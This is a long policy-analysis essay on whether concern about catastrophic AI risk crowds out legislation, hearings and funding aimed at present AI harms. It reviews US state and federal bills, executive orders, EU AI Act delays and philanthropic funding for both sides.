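The record of what legislators work on is good evidence of whether they neglect present AI harms, which surveys of newspaper readers can't show. Each bill has a text, a date and an outcome, so a researcher can test the claim that talk of extinction leads to fewer or weaker laws against present harms. The result depends heavily on which documents she counts and how she sorts them.

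### How to code the documents

The researcher should choose the documents before looking at results. For *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (2026), Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues collected 1,804 state and federal bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025. They searched for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "facial recognition", then dropped bills that used them only in passing, such as an Arizona pornography bill that mentions facial recognition once. They also left out budget bills, which cover too many subjects to classify. That is sensible for most purposes, but a similar rule could miss an important law. New York, for example, passed its 2025 law on AI companions as part of a budget (Gluck, Do and Rice, *The State of State AI*, 2025).

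Next she codes each document as addressing present harms, catastrophe, both or neither. She needs a written rule that a second person can apply without knowing her results. She could base the rule on the California and New York frontier bills of 2025, which Fitzgerald, in *California, New York could become first states to enact laws*, describes as aimed at harm involving dozens of casualties or billion-dollar damage. Any bill that tries to prevent harm on that scale would be coded as addressing catastrophe.

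Titles and keywords are a poor guide to whether a document is about present harms or catastrophe. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan includes a passage on making frontier AI protect free speech. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) groups it with documents on civil and human rights, though a search for "frontier" would put it with catastrophe. The headline of Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) mentions fears of "destruction", but members at that House roundtable also discussed AI pornography and federal workers giving chatbots sensitive data, so the researcher should code it as both catastrophe and present harms. She should code long bills clause by clause, because rules on fairness, privacy and displaced workers are often in bills about something else, as Virginia Commonwealth University found for state bills from 2019 to 2024.

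Then she counts. These figures are invented:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Present-harm bills | 95 (95 percent) | 170 (85 percent) |
| Catastrophe bills | 5 (5 percent) | 30 (15 percent) |
| All AI bills | 100 | 200 |

The share of bills addressing present harms fell by ten percentage points while their number rose by 75, so a critic and an opponent could each cite a figure in their favor. As with newspaper coverage, the researcher needs to estimate how many present-harm bills there would have been without the catastrophe bills, and can do so from similar legislatures that had none. If present-harm bills in those legislatures rose from 95 to 190, the catastrophe bills may have displaced 20.

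If the number of present-harm bills began to fall before anyone proposed a catastrophe bill, something other than catastrophe bills started the decline. The researcher also has to compare odd years with odd years and even years with even years, since Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd years.

Crowding out is unlikely to show up among introduced bills, because a legislator can introduce another one with almost no effort. Hearings, floor votes and staff time are scarcer, so a researcher who finds no crowding out among introduced bills should still check how far those bills advanced.

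### Biden's order, section by section

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. Eight of its thirteen sections contain the instructions. The first three set out purposes, principles and definitions, and the last two deal with administration.

| Section | Main instructions | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Safety and security | Make developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety tests; screen orders for synthetic DNA; study labels for AI-made content | Mostly catastrophe, with some fraud and abuse imagery |
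| 5. Innovation and competition | Ease visas for AI experts; share computing power with researchers; watch for concentration in AI markets | Mostly neither |
| 6. Workers | Report on support for displaced workers; publish principles for employers | Present harms |
| 7. Equity and civil rights | Address discrimination in criminal justice, benefits, hiring and housing | Present harms |
| 8. Consumers, patients, passengers and students | Set up a safety programme for AI in health care; use existing powers against fraud and bias | Present harms |
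| 9. Privacy | Review the personal data that agencies buy; support privacy research | Present harms |
| 10. Government use | Appoint chief AI officers; set minimum safeguards for uses that affect rights or safety | Mostly present harms |
| 11. Work abroad | Develop standards with other countries; plan for AI risks to critical infrastructure | Both |

The order had many more sections on present harms than on catastrophe, which is why Swoboda and colleagues cite it as evidence against the claim that catastrophic risk distracts from present harms. But the sections on present harms tended to have less legal force. The order's most direct duty on AI developers relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, which Biden used to require reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 calculations. The sections on workers and civil rights mostly asked agencies for reports and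 guidance.

No model known at the time had reached that threshold, so the duty applied to future systems. Swoboda and colleagues concede that similar laws could be a distraction, which makes the order a less convincing example for them.

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which Biden's science office published in October 2022, before the extinction letters, gives a rough baseline. It dealt with discrimination, privacy and people's right to an explanation, but none of it was binding. A year later, security had the longest section of the order, which suggests that the White House's idea of the problem had widened. Present harms lost some prominence, but they gained some legal protection in March 2024, when federal agencies got binding rules on their own AI, including a duty to look for discrimination.

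President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Of its measures against catastrophe, the reporting duty ended before the Commerce Department had finished its rule for regular reports, but the government's model-testing institute survived under a new name. Agencies also lost their instructions to address present harms by protecting workers and tackling discrimination. The rules for agencies' own use of AI lasted until April, when the White House budget office replaced them. The new rules still require testing and human oversight for high-impact uses, but drop the separate duty to reduce discrimination.

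Both sides lost something when Trump repealed Biden's order, so the repeal is not a case of one crowding out the other. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, directing officials to find and undo anything done under the repealed order that held back American AI.

### The order against state laws

On 11 December 2025, Trump set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome" and told the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, according to Brennen (2026) in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centres and governments' own use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the proposed federal law, so they don't stop the task force from suing over state laws in those areas.

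The list of exemptions includes neither discrimination nor frontier models. If laws on both stalled, an official might conclude that one issue had displaced the other, when the same federal pressure could have slowed both.

States had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, down from 121 a year earlier, and the number of states passing them fell from 39 to 29. Brennen thinks the order may have steered legislators towards the exempt subjects, though child safety and data centres would probably have attracted attention anyway.

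The administration has restricted or delayed the release of some advanced models on national-security grounds. Advocacy groups want the government to disclose how it reviews these models, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). A count of bills and published orders would not include these reviews and restrictions.

### What the bill counts show

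State AI bills have multiplied. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* gives fewer than 200 in 2023, over 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, gives more than 1,500 for this year's sessions. Counts from different sources can't be combined into a meaningful trend, because they vary widely. For 2025, the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) counted 1,033 bills, while Gluck and colleagues counted only 210. They wanted the bills most likely to affect companies, so they left out elections, crime, housing and some other subjects.

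The number of bills on particular present harms has also grown quickly. State bills on AI and health rose from 15 in 2023 to 168 in 2025, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *State Legislative Trends in Artificial Intelligence and Health (2023-2025)* (2026). NCSL's tracker listed more than 800 AI bills by 20 March 2026, including 188 on deepfakes (Free State Foundation, *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI*, 2026).

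Pham and colleagues provide the best breakdown by subject. They used software to group bills by shared words, then combined the groups into seven subjects. A bill can belong to more than one.

| Subject | Share in 2023 | Share in 2024 | Share in early 2025 | State bills, whole period | Congressional bills, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task forces | 27.3% | 25.6% | 22.4% | 409 | 122 |
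| Synthetic content and generative AI | 17.8% | 32.9% | 21.6% | 497 | 45 |
| Education | 13.4% | 14.2% | 17.4% | 277 | 58 |
| Consumer protection and system regulation | 16.3% | 11.4% | 16.8% | 288 | 31 |
| Health | 8.8% | 7.5% | 9.7% | 170 | 19 |
| Law enforcement | 12.2% | 4.3% | 6.2% | 133 | 11 |
| Social media safety | 4.1% | 4.0% | 5.9% | 96 | 10 |

Consumer protection's share of bills, which includes most rules on biased software, fell by almost a third in 2024 even though the number of bills rose. That share went to synthetic content, mainly deepfakes, which is also a present harm. Law enforcement was the only category with fewer bills in 2024 than in 2023. The drop was slight, and may be partly because four states held no regular session that year.

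None of the seven subjects is catastrophe, but there may still have been bills about it, because the software can absorb a small subject into a larger one. For example, it put a Vermont bill on "inherently dangerous" AI under consumer protection. Gluck and colleagues sorted their 210 bills into narrower categories. Frontier and foundation models made up 2.9 percent of their classifications and AI safety 5.4 percent, compared with 11.7 percent for high-risk decisions, 9.6 percent for employment and 8.8 percent for health. Even if every frontier and safety bill were about catastrophe, there would be only about 20 of them.

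Such a small number of bills could hardly have used up the time legislators had to introduce others. They could still have taken up scarcer resources, since a single contested bill on frontier AI can occupy a committee's lawyers for months.

There is less to count in Congress. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) found 173 pieces of legislation that mentioned AI in 2019 and 2020. Pham and colleagues found 240 federal bills in a slightly longer period, using a stricter rule, so interest clearly grew. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) lists 2023 proposals on political deepfakes, surveillance of workers and the copying of people's voices, so the members who introduced bills that year were not preoccupied with extinction. About half of the 240 bills were at least partly about task forces, and many of those belong under "neither" because a study can look at any harm. A researcher could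 code the congressional AI bills in the Brennan Center's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker* by harm.

### Hearings and the people invited to them

Hearings are scarcer than bills, so they are a better place to look for crowding out. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. One hearing was about journalism, one was about election deepfakes, and three were about rules for AI in general. Industry insiders testified at the last.

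*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes Dario Amodei telling the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2023 that powerful AI might threaten "humanity as a whole". To find out whether such testimony crowded out discussion of present harms, a researcher could time how long senators and witnesses spent on each harm and compare that with earlier AI hearings.

Leach suggests a different reason some present harms might get little time. The participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and she argues that their accounts of AI made some forms of regulation seem infeasible or even un-American. If a committee invites executives and no warehouse workers, it will hear little about warehouse work, whether or not anyone mentions extinction. The researcher should therefore code the witnesses' affiliations as well as the subjects discussed.

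Congress can also make more time for hearings. Its committees held four on AI in one week of September 2025, including one on overriding state laws (Akin, *AI Hearings*, 2025). MeriTalk reported that 19 House members asked on 10 August 2026 for hearings with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic after security incidents involving the companies' models. If the House holds those hearings and cancels a planned one on hiring software, that will be much better evidence of crowding out than any topic's share of the total.

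### Europe's postponed rules

The European Union looks like a clearer case. Its AI Act places duties on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit and policing, and separate duties on general-purpose models. In 2026 the EU changed the timetable through the Digital Omnibus package. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates.

| Rule | Original start | New start |
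|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI-generated intimate imagery made without consent | None | December 2026 |

People facing biased hiring software must wait another 16 months for protection, while the Commission can already act against the makers of the most powerful models. A critic could fairly say that the EU delayed protection against present harms and kept its protection against catastrophe. But all general-purpose models must follow rules on copyright and documentation, and only the most powerful have extra duties on large-scale risks. The ban on intimate imagery is also a new rule against a present harm.

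Industry pressure explains much of the delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. They also wanted a pause for general-purpose models, but didn't get it. The Commission said it delayed the high-risk rules because companies needed technical standards to comply with them, and the standards bodies were late. The rules for general-purpose models had already applied since August 2025, and several leading developers had signed a code of practice on how to follow them.

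Lobbying and late standards therefore explain the pattern better than crowding out does. That conclusion would change if records showed that the Commission had fallen behind on the high-risk rules because it had moved staff to frontier models. Minutes in which officials defended the delay by calling catastrophe more urgent would also support the critics.

### The case for crowding out, and against it

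The best evidence for crowding out is the recent record on broad laws against algorithmic discrimination. No state passed a new stand-alone law on high-risk decisions in 2025, and Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad discrimination protections in 2026. Over the same two years, California, New York and Illinois adopted frontier-risk laws. Europe has also postponed its main rules on biased decisions while making progress on frontier models.

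The weakness of this case is that it relies on timing. Colorado cut back its discrimination law and Virginia's governor vetoed one, but neither state had passed a frontier-risk law that could have taken its place. Gluck and colleagues attribute the retreat to companies and free-market groups that warned of damage to innovation. If another AI subject took legislators' time from discrimination bills, it is more likely to have been companion chatbots than frontier risk. States introduced more than 100 chatbot bills in 2026 and had enacted 14 by July.

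Opponents can point to the steady growth of present-harm bills and to new laws on chatbots, health insurers and pricing, though most introduced bills fail. According to Institute for Family Studies (2026), states enacted 136 of 1,136 AI bills in 2025, and only 26 of the new laws directly regulated AI companies. Counting bills also gives one that creates a task force the same weight as one that imposes a ban. Present-harm bills could therefore make up most of the total even if the laws that mattered most to the people affected never passed.

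On balance, the American record gives little support to the claim that catastrophe bills reduced the number of present-harm bills or laws. It doesn't show whether they weakened particular laws, and it is even less informative about enforcement. A state can pass a deepfake law without hiring anyone to investigate complaints, and a senator can hold a hearing on biased software without increasing a regulator's budget. Testing for crowding out in enforcement would require staff lists and case files. Critics would have good evidence if a regulator took on frontier models and then opened fewer discrimination cases than similar agencies without that duty, even if the discrimination law had not changed.

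## Judging which AI laws can pass: deepfakes, child safety, discrimination and frontier models

An adviser who has ranked the harms still has to judge which bills could become law. How much a bill demands of companies seems to predict its fate better than whether the harm has already happened. Legislators have passed many laws against deepfakes, but Colorado replaced its law on algorithmic discrimination, also a present harm, with a weaker one before the original took effect. Several states have passed frontier-risk laws since California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk, in 2024.

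### Who pays and who gains

The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a small group or on many people. A small group that stands to gain or lose a lot has a reason to organize, but when millions of people would each gain or lose a little, most of them do nothing.

| Wilson's type | Who pays | Who gains | AI examples |
|---|---|---|---|
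| Majoritarian | Many people | Many people | Task forces that study AI at taxpayers' expense |
| Client | Many people | A small group | The TAKE IT DOWN Act and state laws on sexual deepfakes, roughly |
| Entrepreneurial | A small group | Many people | Child-safety rules for chatbots; Colorado's discrimination law; SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and SB 813 |
| Interest-group | A small group | Another small group | The dispute over whether the maker or the user of biased software pays for the damage |

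Sexual deepfake laws don't fit neatly here, because most of their burden falls on offenders and platforms. But offenders don't lobby, and the largest platforms lost little from the laws, so the victims' campaign met almost no organized resistance.

Most of the disputed laws are what Wilson called entrepreneurial. He thought such laws needed a skilled advocate who could speak for the many people who would benefit, often after a scandal had put the opponents on the defensive. His types help to identify who will fight a bill, but not who will win. SB 1047 and SB 53 are both entrepreneurial, yet only SB 53 became law.

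### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor, according to *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

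The Senate passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act unanimously, and the House passed it by 409 to 2. The Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk* lists Meta, Google and the US Chamber of Commerce among more than 120 supporters. CBO (2025), Congress's budget office, estimated that the House version would cost the Federal Trade Commission only $4 million over about five years.

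The main opponents were civil-liberties groups. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that the bill would push platforms to monitor speech, including encrypted messages, according to Privacy Daily's *House Passes Take It Down Act on Near-Unanimous Vote Despite Privacy Concerns* (2025). The objection was serious, but few members of Congress wanted to defend a no vote to teenage victims.

The bill also built on familiar law, since nearly every state already had a law against publishing intimate images without consent, and 30 states explicitly covered sexual deepfakes. However, the drafting may have left a gap, because the criminal part of the act covers "digital forgeries" separately, while the removal duty mentions only "intimate visual depictions". The Congressional Research Service thinks a court could conclude that platforms don't have to remove deepfakes, although the act's definitions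 also support the opposite reading.

Many states have also passed laws on election deepfakes, but these are harder to defend in court because political speech has strong constitutional protection. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two such California laws.

### Two chatbot bills on one governor's desk

In October 2025, Governor Newsom of California signed SB 243, which requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and to remind children that they are talking to a machine. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, campaigned for the bill. Companies bear the cost, and injured users can sue them.

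The same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other dangers. He said it might effectively ban children from using them. Technology companies had lobbied hard against it. The difference was that SB 243, which became law, let companies keep selling the product. Sympathy for the victims can't explain the different outcomes, because both bills aimed to protect the same children.

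Even milder rules can meet resistance. In 2026 Colorado's legislature passed a chatbot bill that requires a suicide protocol and prohibits rewards that keep children talking. It passed 40 to 24 in the House and 24 to 11 in the Senate, according to Colorado Politics' *AI’s rapid growth spurs regulatory reaction in Colorado* (2026). The votes were much closer than those on the state's rewritten discrimination law a few days earlier.

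### How Colorado's discrimination law shrank

Colorado's 2024 law required companies that made or used AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies using the systems also had to run risk-management programmes, assess the systems' effects and review each system every year. The bill passed the House 41 to 22 and the Senate 28 to 7, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

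Technology companies complained that the Colorado bill's definition of AI could cover all software. Consumer advocates objected to the exemption for small businesses and to what one of them, Matt Scherer, called "very weak enforcement provisions", The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. Even the state's main union federation testified against the bill. Governor Jared Polis signed it with a letter listing his own concerns, and said he was comfortable signing because legislators would have almost two years to change it.

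They tried to do so at a special session in August 2025. More than 100 companies and organizations hired about 150 lobbyists, according to Axios Denver figures cited in Simon's *Colorado's AI Act*. Legislators seemed close to a deal, but it collapsed over a clause on joint and several liability. The clause would have let a victim of discrimination collect full damages from either the company that made the software or the one that used it. The legislature instead postponed the law from February to June 2026.

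In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the case. The state agreed temporarily not to enforce the law. By then a working group appointed by Polis had drafted a replacement, which legislators introduced on 1 May and passed eight days later. The vote was 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

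| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care, risk programmes and yearly reviews | No separate duty; older civil-rights laws still apply |
| Telling people | Notice, correction of data and an appeal | Notice, an explanation within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, correction of data and human review |
| Liability in discrimination suits | No rule for dividing it | Makers and users each answer for their share of the fault |
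| Enforcement | By the attorney general | By the attorney general, usually after 60 days' notice to fix the problem |
| Start | February 2026, later June 2026 | January 2027 |

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, said the rewrite dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This is a real loss, because companies no longer have to check for bias and victims of biased software rarely discover it on their own. But the notices will tell some people that a program helped to reject them, and those people could become the witnesses that supporters of the first law mostly lacked.

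### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 would have applied to developers that spent more than $100 million training a model. They would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and pay for yearly outside audits. If a model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage, California's attorney general could have sued its developer for failing to take reasonable care.

The California Senate first passed the bill by 32 to 1. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Newsom vetoed it. Besides his objection about smaller models, he worried about its effect on the industry. He then asked a group of experts for advice, including Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed the bill. They recommended more transparency, reports of serious incidents and protection for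 whistleblowers.

State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, used much of that advice in SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Wiener left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, audits and duty of reasonable care. He also limited the heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which gave start-ups less reason to oppose the bill.

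New York's RAISE Act became weaker after the legislature passed it. The original would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenders. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's SB 53. The deal dropped the ban and cut the top fine to $3 million, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The act takes effect in January 2027.

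Illinois then restored yearly audits, one of the duties Wiener had given up. SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires them from 2028. By then, developers will have been writing safety plans for California for two years, so auditors will have something to check. A state can apparently add a demanding duty more easily once companies have accepted the simpler one it depends on.

Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, also lists California's SB 813, from September 2026, among the year's new laws. The version that state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 proposed that private bodies approved by the state certify AI systems. A developer with a certificate would gain a defence against some injury lawsuits. Certification was voluntary, so companies had less reason to fight it than a compulsory licence.

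### Comparing the explanations

Low compliance costs are the explanation that best fits these cases. Colorado passed two laws on automated decisions, California considered two bills on frontier models, and Governor Newsom had two chatbot bills to sign or veto. Each pair addressed the same harm, and the version that demanded less of companies did better. SB 53 and the rewritten Colorado law mostly require companies to disclose what they do, whereas the earlier versions would also have held them responsible for the results.

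Lobbying is harder to separate from compliance costs, because companies lobby to reduce them. In Colorado, companies defeated the liability clause and won a delay. They lost in Connecticut. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto a broad AI law in 2026, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lobbyists probably influence the details of a duty, which few voters follow, more than they influence whether a state acts at all.

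Identifiable victims help a bill pass, but it can pass without them. Elliston Berry, who was 14 when a boy at her school made deepfakes of her, could describe exactly what the TAKE IT DOWN Act would have done for her. SB 53 passed without anyone who could give a similar account, since no catastrophe had occurred.

The deepfake laws had weak opponents and fit with existing criminal law, and both factors explain well why they passed. Neither factor explains the frontier-risk laws, which regulate some of the world's richest companies and have no close counterpart in criminal law. Those companies resisted less once the duties were lighter.

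Bipartisan agreement mattered in Congress, where Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar led the TAKE IT DOWN Act. It explains less in the states, where Newsom vetoed a bill from his own party and Colorado's Democrats argued mostly with one another. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that nearly all the votes against postponing the Colorado law came from Democrats who wanted it to start on time.

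These are a few well-known bills, and their sponsors rewrote them in response to the pressures the explanations describe. A better test would also include obscure bills that died in committee.

### Can Washington override the states?

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law broadly overriding state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Under Wilson's scheme, the moratorium would count as client politics, because AI companies would have gained a lot while the burden was spread across the public. But state legislators would also have lost power, and they are well organized. In June 2026, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against a House draft that would have frozen state AI laws for three years.

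The Trump administration has also sued states, and it has the support of the Federal Trade Commission. In July 2026, the commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override state laws like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC says the commission has no such power, and no court has settled the question.

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the central duties in the state frontier-risk laws. The bill exempts laws that protect minors and rules for companies that use AI, so its original version threatened work on catastrophic risk more than work on most present harms.

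That could change, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Trahan has proposed letting stronger state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to this. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but they need 60 Senate votes to end a filibuster, and President Trump could veto any bill that passed.

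Companies have a reasonable case for national rules. At a debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), CCIA president Matt Schruers pointed out that some states require online services to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. He also warned that small businesses might leave states where compliance is too hard. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, wanted Congress to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and states to keep control of child safety, deepfakes and fraud.

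### Questions to ask about a new bill

An adviser can put these questions to a new bill, starting with the ones that best separate the cases above:

1. **What must companies do?** Publishing a plan is easier to accept than changing or withdrawing a product.
2. **Who pays if something goes wrong?** The bill is in more danger if companies could owe large damages, or if the makers and users of a system are each trying to make the other pay.
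3. **Will the governor or president accept it?** The adviser should ask their staff which clauses they object to, because a large majority in the legislature may not prevent a veto.
4. **Can someone describe the harm from experience?** If not, the sponsor will probably need a recent incident or support from part of the industry.
5. **Does it extend a law that already works?** Legislators can then rely on familiar definitions and penalties, though the adviser should check that these cover the new technology.
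6. **Could a court or federal law block it?** If so, the sponsor should draft the bill so that its most useful parts can survive alone.

An adviser using these questions would have correctly predicted the TAKE IT DOWN Act's success and the vetoes of SB 1047 and AB 1064. The same adviser would have wrongly expected Colorado's demanding 2024 bill to fail, but it became law despite the governor's doubts. Its distant start date made it easier to sign, but also gave opponents two years to weaken it. Advisers should therefore predict separately whether a bill will pass and whether it will take effect unchanged.

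The third question would have been misleading in Connecticut. A bill similar to Colorado's failed there in 2024, reportedly because Governor Lamont threatened a veto. Anyone relying on that precedent would have expected him to reject the 2026 law that CCIA opposed.

Most of these questions would have wrongly suggested that Utah's HB 286 could pass. The bill would have required large developers to produce safety plans and incident reports, much as SB 53 did, and also a plan to protect children who use chatbots. Its sponsor, Fiefia, was a Republican in a Republican state, and a House committee approved it without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House then used that word in a letter to the Senate's majority leader, and the bill died. An adviser who had asked only about Utah's governor would have missed the White House's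 decisive opposition.

Fiefia, who beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary, plans to reintroduce his bill in 2027. Wiener's second attempt succeeded, so a bill likely to fail may still be worth introducing if its sponsor can learn which clauses opponents won't accept.

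## Counting the money and research on each side

Besides passing laws, people have to study the harm, campaign for the victims and test the systems, and much of that work depends on grants. Critics of extinction talk often say that catastrophe work gets far more money and researchers than work on present harms. An adviser can check this with a ledger of each grant's funder, recipient, purpose and years.

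AI safety funders gave roughly $550 million in 2025, according to a 2026 list based mostly on public information. About $400 million of that came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The list's estimates for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion. On the other side, ten American foundations launched Humanity AI in October 2025 with a pledge of $500 million over five years. That is an average of $100 million a year, less than a fifth of what the safety funders gave in 2025.

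### Checking the headline figures

Coefficient's own figure for 2025 is lower. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grants gives $351 million for technical AI safety, security and building up the field, up from $168 million in 2024. The list's compiler reached $400 million by adding up public grants from two of Coefficient's funds, which may cover slightly different work. Neither number is wrong, but comparing $168 million for 2024 with $400 million for 2025 would exaggerate the growth.

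The forecast for 2026 has held up better. Coefficient Giving says it is on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety this year, and it committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025. Yet in March, its chief executive had warned in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. Other forecasts on the list are rougher. The compiler estimated $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, by doubling its growth over half a year.

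Humanity AI's $500 million pledge is harder to check. The MacArthur Foundation says the partners will support work on democracy, education, culture, labour and security, partly through a pooled fund and partly through their own grants. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reports the first money from the pooled fund, in May 2026. Only $8 million went to named organizations, and the other $10 million was for a later open call. The $8 million is less than 2 percent of the pledge, but the foundations have probably spent much more through their own programmes. Some of them were already funding work on AI, so they might have given part of the $500 million without the pledge.

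### Why the totals mislead

A commitment can cover several years. Coefficient recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Counting both commitments in full in 2026 gives a total of $138 million for that year. If the two organizations spend the money evenly, the total is about $58 million a year. A fair comparison with Humanity AI's yearly average requires spreading Coefficient's grants over their terms too.

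Totals can also count money twice when one funder gives to another. Suppose Coefficient gives $5 million to BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety, and BlueDot passes $4 million of it on to new projects. Adding the two funders' totals gives $9 million, although Coefficient gave only $5 million. The 2026 list's compiler knows about this overlap and thinks it makes little difference. An adviser can avoid double counting by including each dollar only when it reaches the organization that spends it.

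A bigger problem is that a single programme can fund work on both sides. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, appears on the list of safety funders with an estimated $250 million for 2026. But its "AI resilience" programme includes protecting children who use AI, as well as biosecurity and model safety, according to its chair, Bret Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*. The foundation expects to spend at least $1 billion in a year across all its programmes, including research on Alzheimer's disease.

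The OpenAI Foundation also runs a fund for community groups, which counts toward neither side. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes $50 million in grants, including one to a charity that uses AI to help patients get their medical bills forgiven. The foundation has promised another $50 million for 2026, but that money is part of the $1 billion, so adding it would count it twice.

| Funder and programme | Amount | Period | Purpose |
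|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | $351 million | Committed in 2025 | Mostly catastrophe |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | $65 million | Committed in 2025 | Catastrophe, with or without AI |
| Humanity AI, whole pledge | $500 million | Five years from late 2025 | Mostly present harms |
| Humanity AI, first named grants | $8 million | Announced in May 2026 | Mostly present harms |
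| OpenAI Foundation, all programmes | At least $1 billion | One year | Mixed |
| People-First AI Fund, first round | $50 million | Grants from December 2025 | Mostly neither |

Even the rows marked "mostly" contain exceptions. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, a present harm, and Humanity AI gave $500,000 to a Council on Foreign Relations project on AI issues facing the United States and the world. A grant that serves both purposes should go in its own column, because splitting it in half would make the count look more precise than it is.

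### The work that donors don't pay for

Philanthropy pays for only part of the work on either side. Banks employ fraud investigators, social media companies pay moderators to remove sexual deepfakes, and consumer protection agencies take scammers to court. Governments fund university research on both kinds of risk, and some run AI security institutes that test frontier models. AI companies also have their own safety teams. A count that includes safety grants but omits fraud investigators makes present harms look more neglected than they are, and omitting the companies' safety teams does the same for catastrophic risks.

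*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts 255 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from leading AI companies between January 2020 and March 2025, and 438 from leading universities. The companies concentrated on alignment and testing, and gave low priority to risks that arise after a product's release. This suggests that including company research would add less to the total for present harms than to the total for catastrophe, though companies may handle problems after release through staff who don't publish papers.

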